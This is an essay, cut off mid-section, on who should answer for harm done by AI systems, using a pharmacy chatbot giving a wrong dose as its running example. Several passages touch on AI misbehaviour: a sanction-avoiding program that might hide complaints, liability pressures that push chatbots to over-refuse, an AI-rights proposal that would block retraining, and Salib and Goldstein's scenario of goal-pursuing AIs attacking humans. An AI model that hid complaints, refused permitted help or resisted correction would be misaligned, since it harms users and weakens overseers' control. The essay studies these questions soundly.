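# Accountability and incentives for AI systems: why responsibility is placed on operators who can be sanctioned

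## The argument and its premises

Companies and public bodies now let AI systems make or shape decisions that people used to make, such as whether to grant a loan or what to tell a customer who asks about a medicine. When one of those decisions does harm, somebody has to be held responsible. A common argument is that nobody can punish a machine, so it has no reason of its own to answer carefully, and responsibility must therefore rest with a person or organisation that a court or regulator can penalise. People who accept this argument usually also expect whoever faces the penalty to keep the system away from harmful decisions and have it hold back when it is unsure.

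The best-known version is a single page in capital letters, reportedly from an internal IBM training session in 1979. It reads "A computer can never be held accountable" and concludes that a computer "must never make a management decision". Willison (2025) collected the little that is known about its origin in *A computer can never be held accountable*. A Twitter user called @bumblebike posted a photograph of the page in February 2017, probably its first appearance online, and said that it came from IBM training in 1979. A flood destroyed the original in 2019. Another user, Jonty Wareing, wrote to IBM's corporate archives, where an archivist searched several times and found nothing. IBM's branch offices apparently often produced material that never reached the archive, so the failed search is weak evidence either way, but the only source for the date is @bumblebike. IBM has adopted the line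 anyway. In *AI decision-making*, an article on the company's website, Bonderud quotes it as coming from an "IBM Training Manual, 1979" and answers "Maybe" to the question of whether businesses should use AI for management decisions.

The page's argument is missing a step because it gives no reason why a decision-maker must be accountable. In *Don't let machines make decisions*, Swannell offers a reason based on incentives. A firm can withhold a bad manager's bonus or fire the manager, and it expects that threat to produce good decisions, but it can't threaten a computer in the same way. Swannell goes on to doubt that this theory of motivation was the right one to apply to computers. The philosopher Trystan Goetze gives a different reason in *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making*, a post on the American Philosophical Association's blog. Someone refused a loan by a human adviser can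 ask for the reasons, dispute them, and complain to a supervisor or a regulator. Goetze argues that when a computer makes the decision, the applicant may have nobody to ask and no clear place to complain. Evidence against one argument can leave the other unaffected, because Swannell's concerns care before the decision and Goetze's concerns redress after it.

Also in 1979, the philosopher James Moor asked nearly the same question in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* and wanted evidence to settle it. He thought a computer's competence should be tested like anyone else's. He would judge it by its track record when each decision is clearly right or wrong, as in betting on horses, but give more weight to the reasons offered for a decision when even experts disagree. His example of the harder kind was MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on drugs for bacterial infections. It used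 more than 200 rules and could explain which of them had led to its advice. In a preliminary evaluation, experts found its recommendations acceptable in 75% of cases.

After competence, Moor considers the consequences of letting computers decide. If computers drove cars with far fewer deaths, and accidents rose sharply whenever people overrode them, Moor thinks there would be a good moral argument for not letting people override them. The only decisions he thinks computers should never make are those about our basic goals and values.

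Yet Moor accepts the first half of the IBM page. Computers cause things to happen, but they are not legally or morally responsible for them: "One cannot sue a computer." Moor concludes that people have a continuing duty to supervise the computer by asking how anyone has shown it to be competent and why it is better to use it than a person. The IBM page bases a ban on the same premise. Goetze's APA post in effect replies to Moor that the problem remains however accurate the computer is, since an accurate system still makes some errors and someone has to answer for them. That seems right, but it is a reason to make a person responsible for the machine, as the common argument concludes, rather than to prefer a less accurate human.

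### What accountability is

The rest of this discussion uses one example. A pharmacy chain puts a chatbot on its website, and a parent asks it how much of a liquid painkiller to give a small child who is already taking another medicine. The chatbot can state a dose or tell the parent to speak to the pharmacist on call. The chain is the *operator*, the organisation that puts the system to use and can be made to answer for what it does. The company that trained the model is the *developer*. Suppose the chatbot states a dose that is too high, and the child ends up in hospital.

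"Accountability" often means little more than good behaviour. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), wanted something narrow enough to check, and defined it as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The forum can be a court, a regulator, a parliament or a superior. The relationship has three parts:

- the actor has to explain and justify its conduct to the forum;
- the forum can ask questions and pass judgement;
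- the actor may face consequences.

Bovens notes that scholars disagree about whether the third part belongs in the definition, but keeps it because the possibility of sanctions, even if nobody imposes one, distinguishes being held to account from merely providing information. Bovens writes "consequences" because "sanctions" sounds too legal. An ombudsman often has no power to fine anyone but still gets results, and having to explain oneself in front of television cameras can be painful enough to count as a consequence.

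Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, applies the same three parts to AI and finds them as far back as Magna Carta, which let twenty-five elected barons demand an explanation from the king of England and use force if he gave no redress. Kun states that there is no accountability without the last part, a sanction. In most of Kun's examples, a company, a team of developers or a policymaker has to answer questions about the AI system. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) instead examines what it would take for a software agent itself to participate in an accountability relationship.

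Three other ideas are closely related to accountability. *Causal responsibility* only means having helped to bring something about, and the chatbot has that, as a burst pipe would for a flood. *Moral responsibility* requires more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) lists three conditions that most accounts share: a causal link to the outcome, with some control over it; knowledge of what might follow; and freedom to have acted otherwise. *Liability* is a legal duty to pay for harm. Either liability or accountability can exist without the other. The chain's insurer might quietly pay the family without anyone explaining why the chatbot gave that dose, or a regulator might question the chain about a wrong dose that the parent happened not to use. An earlier version of the entry, by Kari Gwen Coleman, reports the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's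 advice to keep the two apart, since liability is about punishing and compensating, while accountability covers the conduct of everyone involved.

Kun regards reward and punishment as tools for steering actors towards better conduct in future. If that is all they are, Masley's *It's much easier to hold computers accountable* raises a difficulty for that view. Masley points out that engineers can monitor a computer constantly and reprogram it at the first sign of trouble, which nobody may do to an employee. He calls this holding computers to account. It doesn't meet Bovens's definition, because the computer doesn't explain its conduct to anyone, but it may well make the computer behave better. So even if nobody can hold a machine to account, it may still be possible to make it behave carefully.

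### Four premises and a conclusion

Laid out in steps, with a *sanction* meaning a cost that someone imposes on an actor because of its conduct (damages, a fine, lost work, prison), the argument is this:

1. Nobody can sanction an AI system.
2. An agent that nobody can sanction has no reason to be careful.
3. Courts, regulators, employers and customers can sanction people and organisations.
4. The prospect of a sanction moves people and organisations to avoid harmful decisions, and to abstain when unsure. (To *abstain* is to decline to answer or act, or to pass the decision to someone else.)
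5. So responsibility must sit with people and organisations.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett makes nearly all of this argument in *Will AI Achieve Consciousness?* (2019). He argues that robots are "too invulnerable" to make a credible promise. He proposes licensing the operators of AI systems, "just as we license pharmacists", and bonding them, which means requiring them to put up a financial guarantee against their own failures. Insurers would then pressure developers to look for weaknesses in their products and disclose them. Dennett also proposes a version of abstention, compulsory lists of the questions a system cannot responsibly answer, and heavy penalties for manufacturers who overlook flaws.

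Premise 1 looks obvious in the pharmacy example, because the chatbot has no money to pay a fine and no licence to lose. The chain could delete it or have the developer retrain it, and whether either would count as punishment depends on what punishment is. That question needs philosophical analysis, because measurements of the chatbot couldn't settle it without a prior view on what to look for.

Premise 2 is more ambiguous. If the chatbot has nothing at stake, the consequences for it are the same whether it gives the right dose, gives the wrong dose or says "ask the pharmacist". But "no reason to be careful" can mean that the chatbot has no motive to be careful, or that nothing makes it careful. The argument depends on the second meaning, but the first is the one that sounds true. A pharmacy's scales, for example, weigh accurately without any motive to do so. Experiments on models can test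 the second meaning directly by raising the penalty for a wrong answer, in training or in the instructions, and checking whether the model abstains more often and does so when it should. Decision theory provides the standard for when it should abstain, by working out how sure a system should be before it answers.

Premise 3 is uncontroversial as a general statement, since a court can order the chain to pay damages and a regulator can close a branch. It may fail in particular cases, if the company has no money or the sanction falls on the wrong person. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) says responsibility should rest with people who have both "discretionary space" and "aversion to punishment". The researcher Madeleine Elish calls people with only the second moral crumple zones, after the part of a car that takes the impact. A pharmacist on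 the night shift who must answer for the chatbot but cannot change it or switch it off would be one. Court cases and incident reports show who had to pay or explain in practice.

The argument depends most on premise 4. The pharmacy chain foresees a lawsuit, so it tests the chatbot before launch and has it send doubtful questions to the pharmacist. Bovens, whom Kun quotes on this, expected public bodies to behave similarly, with many actors anticipating a bad verdict and adjusting their policies beforehand. Moor worried that economic incentives would instead press people to stop asking whether the computer was any good. In the pharmacy, both pressures are financial and affect the same manager, who saves on staff every time the chatbot answers and loses money only if a wrong answer leads to a claim. Economists can work out in theory when the threat of having to pay outweighs the saving. Finding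 out whether it does in practice requires experiments on people and evidence from fields with a long record of liability, such as medicine and driving.

Premise 4 also contains two predictions, and one can be true while the other is false. A chain that fears sanctions might have its chatbot refuse every question about doses. The chatbot would then never state a wrong dose, but the parent of a feverish child at midnight would get no help, even when the answer is printed on the bottle.

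Statement 5, the conclusion, depends on a value judgement that evidence can't establish, namely that responsibility belongs wherever placing it will improve conduct. Even if we accept that judgement, the four premises don't establish whether the operator or the developer should be responsible, since a court can make either pay. The case for holding the operator responsible is that the chain decides what the chatbot may answer and when a pharmacist takes over, though the developer controls the training. A reader could also reject premise 2 and still accept the conclusion, because the child's family needs someone who can pay and someone who can explain what happened, however careful the chatbot was.

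### How training by reward works

Much of the dispute over premise 2 depends on how a language model comes to behave as it does. A language model is a program that takes some text and assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. It writes by repeatedly picking from those probabilities. The probabilities depend on many adjustable values, called weights, which the developer first sets by training the model to predict large amounts of existing text. Reinforcement learning, or training by reward, usually follows. The model writes several answers to the same question, and a grader scores each answer. The grader can be a person, a second model that imitates people's ratings, or a program that checks the answer against a known one. The training algorithm then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring answers less probable, and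 the process repeats over many questions.

One common form of the method uses each answer's score minus the average score of the batch. Suppose the model writes four answers to the parent's question: one correct dose, two wrong doses, and one referral to the pharmacist. The grader gives 1 for a correct dose, 0 for a referral and −3 for a wrong dose. The average is −1.25, so the correct dose is 2.25 above it, the referral 1.25 above it, and each wrong dose 1.75 below it. Training therefore makes both the correct dose and the referral more likely. If a wrong dose instead scores 0, as it would in an ordinary exam, the average becomes 0.25. The referral is then 0.25 below average, the same as each wrong dose, so training makes referrals less likely.

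Adjusting a program's weights according to its results is an old idea. Moor describes Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which played many games, sometimes against itself, and changed the weights it gave to different features of the board until it beat a human champion. The program did not need to dread losing for this to work. A training score changes the weights directly, whereas a sanction in premise 4 works because somebody expects it.

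A fine and a training penalty also affect the chatbot differently. In a typical deployment, the model's weights stay fixed while customers use the system, so fining the pharmacy chain does not by itself change the chatbot. The fine changes the next answer about a dose only if someone at the chain rewrites the instructions, adds a filter, or persuades the developer to retrain the model with a different penalty for wrong answers.

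## Philosophical analysis: can a machine be punished or held to account?

When the pharmacy chain learns about the wrong dose, it can ask the developer to retrain the chatbot, restrict what it answers, or withdraw it. These measures outwardly resemble sending a person on a training course, suspending their licence, or imprisoning them. Lawyers and philosophers usually list five purposes of punishment: incapacitation, rehabilitation, deterrence, retribution and public condemnation. Some of these apply to machines much better than others.

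### The purposes of punishment

Incapacitation means stopping an offender from doing more harm, and it applies to machines almost completely. Once the chain switches the chatbot off, no branch can get another wrong dose from it. But another chain may run the same model, and if the developer has published the weights for anyone to download, nobody can recall every copy.

Rehabilitation also looks easy. Gogoshin (2024) writes in *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI* that AI systems, unlike humans, "can be readily reformed". Retraining changes a model's weights directly, whereas a course for careless pharmacists has to persuade them. Whether the change holds up in untested situations is an empirical question. A reader commenting on Masley's post gives a reason to doubt it: an engineer could find the faulty line in a system written by hand and trust the repair, but a trained model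 has no such line.

Deterrence works by making people expect punishment. A training penalty may achieve the same result in the machine that receives it without any such expectation. But deterrence is also aimed at people who haven't done anything wrong yet. Deleting one chatbot doesn't change the weights of any other, so it doesn't warn them the way ending one pharmacist's career warns every other pharmacist in town. It may frighten other pharmacy chains that run chatbots, but in that case the deterrent works on operators.

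Retribution is much harder to apply to a machine. In *Killer Robots*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007) asks who could be held responsible for a war crime by an autonomous weapon, and considers punishing the weapon itself. A court could dock any wages it earned, restrain it through its programming, or destroy it. Sparrow doubts that any of this would be punishment, because on the most plausible theories the punished party must suffer in a way that we find morally compelling. A mechanical fault would not satisfy a grieving relative who asked whether the machine had suffered enough. For this to be punishment, we would also have to feel that we had seriously wronged the machine if it later turned out to be innocent, and nobody feels that about a chatbot that a pharmacy took offline by mistake.

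Sparrow thinks that deterrence probably also requires suffering, and that only rehabilitation might not. The claim about deterrence seems too strong, because deterrence requires only that the prospect of a penalty changes what an agent does, whether or not the agent would suffer.

Publicly condemning a chatbot can serve some of the purposes of blame but not others. Gogoshin surveys the main theories of what blame is for, and several treat it as a message to the wrongdoer. The philosopher Miranda Fricker, for example, thinks blame aims to inspire remorse. A chatbot will apologize on request, but its apology is no evidence of remorse. Other theories treat blame as a protest, which can seek acknowledgement from the wider community as well as from the wrongdoer. A regulator who announces that the dose was wrong and the child deserved better makes that protest, however the chatbot responds.

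Premise 1, that nobody can sanction an AI system, is true if the chatbot has no interests of its own, because deleting it would then not harm it. But the purposes of punishment that matter most to the next child whose parent asks about a dose are incapacitation and rehabilitation, and neither requires harming the chatbot.

### Whether a machine can explain itself

Bovens's definition of accountability also requires the actor to explain and justify its conduct to a forum. A commenter under Masley's post compares an AI with a driver who has run over a cat. The commenter argues that the driver's explanation may be partly reconstructed memory but draws on thinking that took place, while an AI would generate a plausible story with no connection to its actual computation. Gogoshin gives this contrast less weight, since people are also very good at inventing reasons afterwards.

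*Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* (Hooker, 2018) sets a lower bar for agency. It counts a machine as an agent if we can reasonably explain its behaviour both by its circuitry and by the reasons it gives. Hooker's example is a household robot that has stopped doing the dishes. When asked why, it says that its mechanic found rust in its joints and advised it to avoid water until it gets a rustproof coating. Hooker thinks the owner can rationally regard the robot as an agent if they can routinely talk to it like this.

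The owner can check the robot's story by ringing the mechanic. Similarly, a forum that can't inspect a machine's computation can still check the machine's stated reasons against outside evidence. If the chatbot attributes the dose to a table for older children, the chain can look for that table and test whether removing it changes the answer. So a machine can supply some of the material for an explanation, but somebody at the chain still has to justify offering the chatbot to parents, because the chatbot didn't make that decision.

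### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers question the common argument that we should hold people responsible because we can't hold the machine responsible, since they think this can be unfair. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control. Someone who uses a candle properly and burns the house down is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because a user can't expect a candle to explode. Similarly, when a manufacturer tells operators in a manual what a machine will do, control of the machine passes to the operators, and so does responsibility for it.

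Matthias argues that learning machines break this arrangement. Suppose the lifts in an office tower learn from the building's traffic, and one day they leave an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour. She misses a meeting, at great cost. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted the failure, because the system had altered its own settings since installation, and no operator told it to strand her. A system that learns by trial and error has to make errors, so the mistake isn't a programming defect. Nobody had enough control to be fairly blamed, and Matthias calls such cases the responsibility gap. He doesn't think giving up these machines is realistic.

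The pharmacy chatbot is a slightly different case, since its weights stay fixed while customers use it. But Matthias's other worry does apply, because nobody can tell what a neural network has learned by reading its weights. The chain can only infer what the chatbot will do by testing it.

I don't think lack of control over the particular answer is enough to clear the operator of responsibility, though. Matthias himself grants in a footnote that the manufacturer might still be responsible for selling lifts of this type without properly advertising the dangers. Similarly, somebody at the chain chose to let the chatbot state doses, even if nobody chose the wrong dose. A drug company that knows one patient in ten thousand will react badly can't say which patient it will be, but we still expect it to answer for selling the drug and for the warning on the box. Matthias dismisses such statistical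 knowledge because it is no guarantee against errors, but an operator can decide whether a risk is worth running without a guarantee.

Sparrow considers a version of this reply for weapons. An officer who orders an artillery barrage accepts that some shells will land off target, and is responsible when they do. Sparrow accepts this comparison for existing autonomous weapons. But he thinks that as weapons come to choose their own targets, the officer's orders will influence the outcome without determining it, and blaming the officer will become unfair. He compares blaming the programmers to blaming parents for what their adult children do. Since he also thinks that a just war requires someone to be responsible for each death, he concludes that using such weapons would be unethical.

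Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who have enough autonomy to escape their commander's control but too little to deserve punishment. The comparison partly weakens his case, because we judge a commander who sends children into battle very harshly, in part for sending fighters who couldn't answer for what they did. Sparrow could reply that the commander is guilty of using children, not of each killing. But the common argument for holding operators responsible may require only that a pharmacy chain, for example, be answerable for its decision to use the machine.

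Putting a person in charge of the final decision doesn't necessarily help. Sparrow describes a fighter pilot who decides when to fire but relies on a computer to identify hostile aircraft. If the computer is wrong, it isn't clear that the pilot is to blame. A night pharmacist who approves doses from the chatbot's summaries is in much the same position.

### Money and the wish for retribution

Much of the unfairness depends on what we ask people to bear. Danaher (2016), in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, distinguishes paying compensation from deserving punishment. The law can fill gaps in compensation fairly easily. It can impose *strict liability*, which makes someone pay for harm however careful they were. It can also make one party liable for another's acts, as employers often are for their employees' acts, or set up an insurance fund.

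The gap in retribution is harder to fill. When something terrible happens, people look for a culprit who deserves to suffer. As robots do more, they will cause more of the harm. But robots lack the mental states needed to deserve blame, and their makers usually neither intended the harm nor acted recklessly. A large team shares whatever blame is left, so each member bears little of it.

Danaher cites psychological studies as evidence that people wish to punish. In these studies, people match punishments to how blameworthy the offender was, sometimes even when they claim to care about deterrence. They will also punish someone who breaks a group's norms, though doing so leaves them worse off. Danaher admits that a strict believer in retribution needn't see a gap, since nobody who deserves punishment is escaping it. He worries that people whose wish to punish goes unsatisfied may find scapegoats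 or lose trust in the law.

Companies could take advantage of this. One study that Danaher describes found that people blamed a delivery robot more when it had more autonomy, and less when it explained what it was doing. Another found that people held robots more responsible the more human they looked. A manufacturer that wanted people to blame its robots would therefore have a reason to make them look human and not explain what they were doing.

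Under one proposal, based on the military idea of command responsibility, a company's senior managers would agree in advance to answer for whatever its robots do. This might encourage them to test the robots more and build in an off switch. But Danaher points to the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita, whom the Allies executed for his troops' crimes in the Philippines even though communications had broken down and he allegedly didn't know about the crimes. Making a pharmacy chain pay damages avoids most of this difficulty, because a defendant can owe money without deserving to suffer.

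### Whether the gap matters

Gogoshin accepts that machines can't deserve blame and that this leaves gaps, but rejects the assumption that the gaps threaten something valuable. Gogoshin argues that holding people responsible has two main benefits, encouraging good behaviour and getting wrongdoers to repair the harm, and that blame is often bad at producing either. Research on people with addictions suggests that blame can make it harder for them to change their behaviour. Blame can also teach people to avoid censure instead of harm, like a driver who keeps to the speed limit only to avoid a fine.

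Gogoshin's main examples of doing without blame come from the philosopher Bruce Waller. In its early years, Toyota fired workers for mistakes on the assembly line, so workers hid them, and cars left the factory with multiple defects. The company later welcomed reports of mistakes and looked for their causes in the system, and it became known for quality. Air traffic control made a similar change, and errors then fell dramatically. Gogoshin proposes that everyone with a legitimate stake in an AI system's use should agree to it beforehand, knowing the system's purpose and error rate.

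Two success stories, chosen by an opponent of blame and given without figures, are not much evidence. Toyota as a company also still faced sanctions, since customers who disliked its cars could buy someone else's. The example supports a mixed system, in which the organisation is sanctioned for its errors but doesn't punish employees who report them. It does count against a simple version of premise 4, because the threatened workers responded by hiding their mistakes.

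Gogoshin summarises several less radical replies. Königs thinks responsibility gaps exist but are no great cause for concern, partly because sanctions aimed at future conduct can satisfy the public's desire for justice. Kiener suggests that the people who developed or used an AI system can *take* responsibility for a harm they weren't to blame for, by explaining what happened, apologising, checking on the injured and preventing a repeat. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish culpability from public accountability, among other forms of responsibility. These replies fit the pharmacy well, because the chain can give the family and the regulator a full explanation even if nobody there did anything blameworthy.

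### Correction instead of punishment

According to premise 2, an agent nobody can sanction has no reason to be careful. The most serious challenge to this premise is that punishment may only ever have been a substitute for more effective methods. We threaten people because using those methods on them would be monstrous, but with software they are ordinary maintenance. To show what they would look like with people, Masley imagines a manager who notices that an employee called Martha keeps getting a topic wrong, performs neurosurgery on her and reports that she's fine now. He also imagines a company that kills 20 million customer representatives because a few of them gave dangerous advice, then replaces them all with better ones.

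Masley calls social punishment "a pretty clumsy, often useless tool", because many people who experience it still behave terribly. It also requires catching the offender. A driver who hits someone's pet can speed off before anyone reads the number plate, but a driverless car has cameras all around it and the company's name on the side.

The pharmacy example shows how strong this objection is, because the chain can correct its chatbot much faster than disciplinary hearings improve a whole company's pharmacists. The hospital reports the overdose in the morning. The chain finds the conversation in its records, changes the chatbot's instructions, tests the change on a thousand variations of the question, and has it working in every branch by evening.

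Hooker reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. An agent's behaviour has physical causes, so if responsibility implies that the agent could have chosen otherwise, perhaps no agent is responsible for anything. Hooker thinks ethics is better off without the idea of responsibility. He still allows coercion, as long as it prevents only the unethical behaviour. For example, if a robot destroys the furniture whenever its owner is away, and does nothing else, the owner may lock it in a closet. If we stop asking who deserves blame, we still have to find restraints and incentives that produce good conduct.

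However, Hooker thinks it would be wrong for owners to throw an autonomous robot in the trash just because they want a new one. Sparrow argues that a machine we could truly punish would be a full moral person, whose destruction should trouble us as much as a soldier's death. So we may not be free to rewire a punishable machine at will, and Masley's argument relies on that freedom.

For today's chatbots, the better reply is that somebody has to correct their mistakes. In the pharmacy story, the chatbot did nothing about its own mistake. Staff at the chain read the report, found the conversation and paid for the tests. A chain that loses nothing from wrong doses might not bother. Masley himself says that driverless-car companies have a strong incentive to change because even minor bad press is likely to cost them a lot of money.

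I think the objection defeats premise 2 as worded. The premise should instead be that a machine is about as careful as somebody makes it, and that whoever does so needs a reason to make the effort. The reason doesn't have to be a sanction, since most pharmacists and engineers already want to avoid poisoning children. The common argument therefore needs a further claim, that goodwill fails often enough to make penalties necessary.

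### The corporation as a test case

Corporations are a natural test of these arguments because they feel nothing, yet we regularly sanction them. Suppose a court orders the pharmacy chain to pay two million dollars. The chain isn't hurt in Sparrow's sense, but its profits fall and its owners complain. The manager who approved the chatbot worries about her bonus, so she has the dose questions sent to a pharmacist.

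So we can sanction something that has no feelings, as long as it has something to lose and the prospect of losing it can affect its decisions. The chain has assets to lose, and its managers can act on that prospect. If we gave the chatbot a bank account and fined that instead, its answers would stay the same unless someone had built a connection between the balance and the answers. The corporation therefore doesn't show that we could sanction a machine on its own, because corporate sanctions work through people who have something at stake.

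The definition of deterrence does not rule out a machine playing the managers' role. A program that forecasts fines and avoids actions likely to incur them would respond to a threat in the relevant way, whether or not it felt anything. Someone would still have to build it that way and keep it from finding easier ways to avoid the fines, such as hiding complaints.

Punishing a corporation doesn't satisfy the desire for retribution in the way that punishing a person does. Danaher notes that after the 2008 financial crisis, many people were dissatisfied with fines on banks and wanted individual bankers punished. Fining a chatbot is unlikely to satisfy that desire if fining a bank, which is made up of people, does not.

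### Property, duties and legal personality for AI

Some writers want to give AI systems the features that make corporations sanctionable. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) treats personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society can separate and assign as needed. Under this approach, a legal system could make an AI subject to sanctions without deciding whether it is conscious and without letting it vote.

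Under maritime law, when a ship causes damage and its owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies, a court can arrest the ship and sell it to pay the claim. Leibo and colleagues use this as their model for an AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner has died. If the agent did harm, a court could seize its money or "arrest" its software. The agent would need a stable identity, such as an entry in a register, so that a court could find it.

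Seizing the agent's money would compensate victims, and an agent that could no longer pay for its servers would stop running. It is less clear that the threat of seizure would deter harm. Arresting a ship puts pressure on an owner who wants it back, but an ownerless agent has no one to pressure in this way. The threat would change the agent's conduct only if the agent itself considered the risk of losing its money when deciding what to do.

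Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, consider more capable systems that make long-term plans in pursuit of goals humans don't share. They argue that humans and such systems would by default face a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does, although both would prefer peace. In an example with invented numbers, each side gets 3 points if neither attacks and 1 point if both do. If only one attacks, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Attacking always earns a side one point more than holding back, so both attack and get 1 point each.

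Their remedy is to let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for certain wrongs. Both sides could then trade, which would give them something to lose by breaking the peace. Suppose trade is worth 2 to each side for as long as both hold back. Peace now brings each side 5, while attacking a peaceful partner still brings only 4. Attacking is still the best response to an attack, so in this example trade makes peace stable but doesn't guarantee it. An earlier version of *AI Rights for Human Safety* claims that a right not to be needlessly harmed, like the one some animals have, would do little. One reason, given in *Beyond Control*, a summary of the argument, is that humans could abandon a promise not to attack that had become a burden, just when it mattered most.

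In a commentary for LawAI, Salib and Goldstein say that law will need to govern such systems directly instead of through human intermediaries. That would make premise 1 false for those systems, because they would have property at stake and plans that depended on it, but not for the pharmacy chatbot. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) explains that, in economic terms, property rights determine what rewards an actor receives, so giving them to an AI amounts to giving it a *reward function*, the measure of success that it acts to increase. For the chatbot, that would mean training it to increase the chain's profits, which is not the same as training it to protect the child.

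Giving an AI rights can also make it harder to correct. *Against Coercion* (2026) proposes that an AI should own its weights and the computing power it needs, and that this right should be as inalienable as a person's right to bodily integrity. Taken literally, the proposal would give the AI something to lose, but would also stop a court from seizing the system or ordering its retraining.

The main objection to legal personality is that it could protect the people behind the machine. In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making sophisticated robots "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. Bryson, Diamantis and Grant replied in *Of, For, and By the People* (2017) that such persons would be difficult to hold accountable when they violated other people's rights, and that this outweighed any moral interest in giving them the status.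 They accept that the law can make almost anything a legal person, as it has with companies and rivers. But they worry because some earlier legal persons of this kind have been accountable but without funds, and others well funded but unaccountable. Idaho and Utah have passed statutes against legal personhood for AI.

The pharmacy chain could easily exploit this status by registering the chatbot as a legal person, putting a thousand dollars in its account and telling the injured child's family to sue the chatbot. The objection is weakest for Leibo and colleagues' ownerless agent, because there is no one behind it to protect. Where there is an operator, the law could require the chatbot to carry insurance, or keep the chain liable alongside it. But if the chain remains liable, making the chatbot a legal person only gives the family one more account to collect from.

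## Economic theory: how liability gives an operator a reason to take care

Whether the threat of a court order to pay for the child's injuries makes the pharmacy chain more careful depends on what care costs, how much the chain has to lose, and how likely anyone is to collect damages. Economists have studied this question since the early 1970s, mostly with drivers and factories in mind. They assume that a firm does whatever costs it least, then look for legal rules that make the firm's cheapest option the best one for everyone else too.

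### Weighing care against accidents

*Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005) sets out the basic model. A firm spends an amount *x* on care. More care lowers the probability of an accident, *p(x)*, but each extra dollar lowers it by less than the one before. An accident does harm *h*, so the expected harm is *p(x)h* and the total cost to society is *x + p(x)h*. The best level of care minimizes this total, and some accidents usually still happen at that level.

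Suppose a wrong dose from the chatbot would do $1,000,000 of harm, and the chance of one in a year is 5% without precautions. For $20,000, the chain can test the chatbot and have it send doubtful questions to the pharmacist, which cuts the chance to 1%. For another $15,000, it can have someone review every answer about doses, which cuts the chance to 0.5%.

| Care taken | Cost of care | Chance of accident | Expected harm | Total cost |
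|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 5% | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Testing and referral | $20,000 | 1% | $10,000 | $30,000 |
| Testing, referral and full review | $35,000 | 0.5% | $5,000 | $40,000 |

Testing and referral prevent $40,000 of expected harm for $20,000, so they are worth having. The full review prevents only another $5,000 for its $15,000. (The $1,000,000 has to cover the child's suffering as well as the hospital bill, and courts find suffering hard to price.)

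If nobody can make the chain pay, its cheapest option is to do nothing, because the family bears the harm. Shavell shows that firms would take the right amount of care without liability if customers could see how risky each firm's product was, because customers would pay less for the dangerous ones. But if customers know only the average risk across all firms, a firm gains nothing by being safer than its rivals, so none of them spends anything on care. A parent who opens a chatbot at midnight can't compare its error rate with another pharmacy's, so the case for liability is strong here.

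### Strict liability and negligence

Under strict liability the chain pays for every accident, so its own expected costs are those in the last column of the table, and it chooses testing and referral. Under *negligence* it pays only if it took less care than the law requires. If the court sets that standard at testing and referral, the chain can spend $20,000 to meet it and owe nothing even when an accident happens, or spend nothing and face an expected bill of $50,000, so it again chooses testing and referral.

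Both rules therefore lead firms to take the same care, and in this simple setting premise 4 holds. But the rules differ in how much of the risky activity firms undertake. Suppose the chatbot saves the chain $25,000 a year in staff time. Even with the best care, it costs society $30,000 a year, $20,000 for care and $10,000 in expected harm, so the chain shouldn't run it. Under strict liability, the chain would lose $5,000 a year by running it, so it has pharmacists answer the phones instead. Under negligence, the chain pays only for care, so it runs the chatbot at a profit of $5,000 while its customers bear the $10,000 of expected harm.

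Under negligence, courts also have to work out how much care would have been best and how much the firm took. They can't take into account precautions they can't see, such as how often a driver checks the rear-view mirror, which is Shavell's example. For the chain, this might be how attentively staff read the chatbot's transcripts. On new technology, the law professor Gabriel Weil argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that negligence requires only established safety practices, whereas a strictly liable firm gains from finding better ones. Most accidents nevertheless fall under negligence. Courts mainly reserve strict liability for unusually dangerous activities such as using explosives, and an essay in Noema argues that the law should put frontier AI in the same class as dynamite and wild animals.

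The model gives less support to the other half of premise 4, that a firm facing liability will have its system abstain when it should. Shavell shows that when courts may misjudge how careful a firm was, firms tend to take too much care, because a little extra protects them from large damages. Refusing questions is an easy way to get that protection. The model also assumes that a strictly liable firm collects the benefit of its activity, so it undertakes the right amount by weighing that benefit against the harm. But if the chatbot is free, a parent who gets a correct dose at midnight may pay the chain nothing for it, and a parent who gets a refusal usually can't sue. The chain then pays for its wrong answers without earning anything from many of its right ones, which gives it a reason to refuse too much. Weil would keep the liability and directly subsidise the benefits that firms can't collect.

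### Firms that cannot pay

All of this assumes that the firm can pay $1,000,000. If its assets, *y*, are smaller, the firm can lose only *y*, however large the judgment.

Under strict liability, a firm that takes care spends $20,000 and still faces a 1% chance of losing everything. A firm that takes no care faces a 5% chance. Care is the cheaper choice when

20,000 + 0.01*y* ≤ 0.05*y*,

which means that *y* must be at least $500,000. A firm worth $300,000 would spend $20,000 to reduce its expected loss by $12,000, so it doesn't bother, although the same precautions would spare its customers $40,000 of expected harm.

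Under negligence, a careful firm owes nothing after an accident, so care is the cheaper choice when

20,000 ≤ 0.05*y*,

which means that *y* must be at least $400,000. The threshold is lower because care removes the firm's liability altogether, while under strict liability it only makes a payout less likely. A firm worth $450,000 would therefore take care under negligence but not under strict liability.

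Economists call firms that can't pay in full *judgment-proof*. The analysis goes back to *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986), which gives the example of an electricity company with $100 million in assets that is considering a nuclear plant that could do billions in damage. The company may spend too little on safety, and may also build a plant that shouldn't be built at all.

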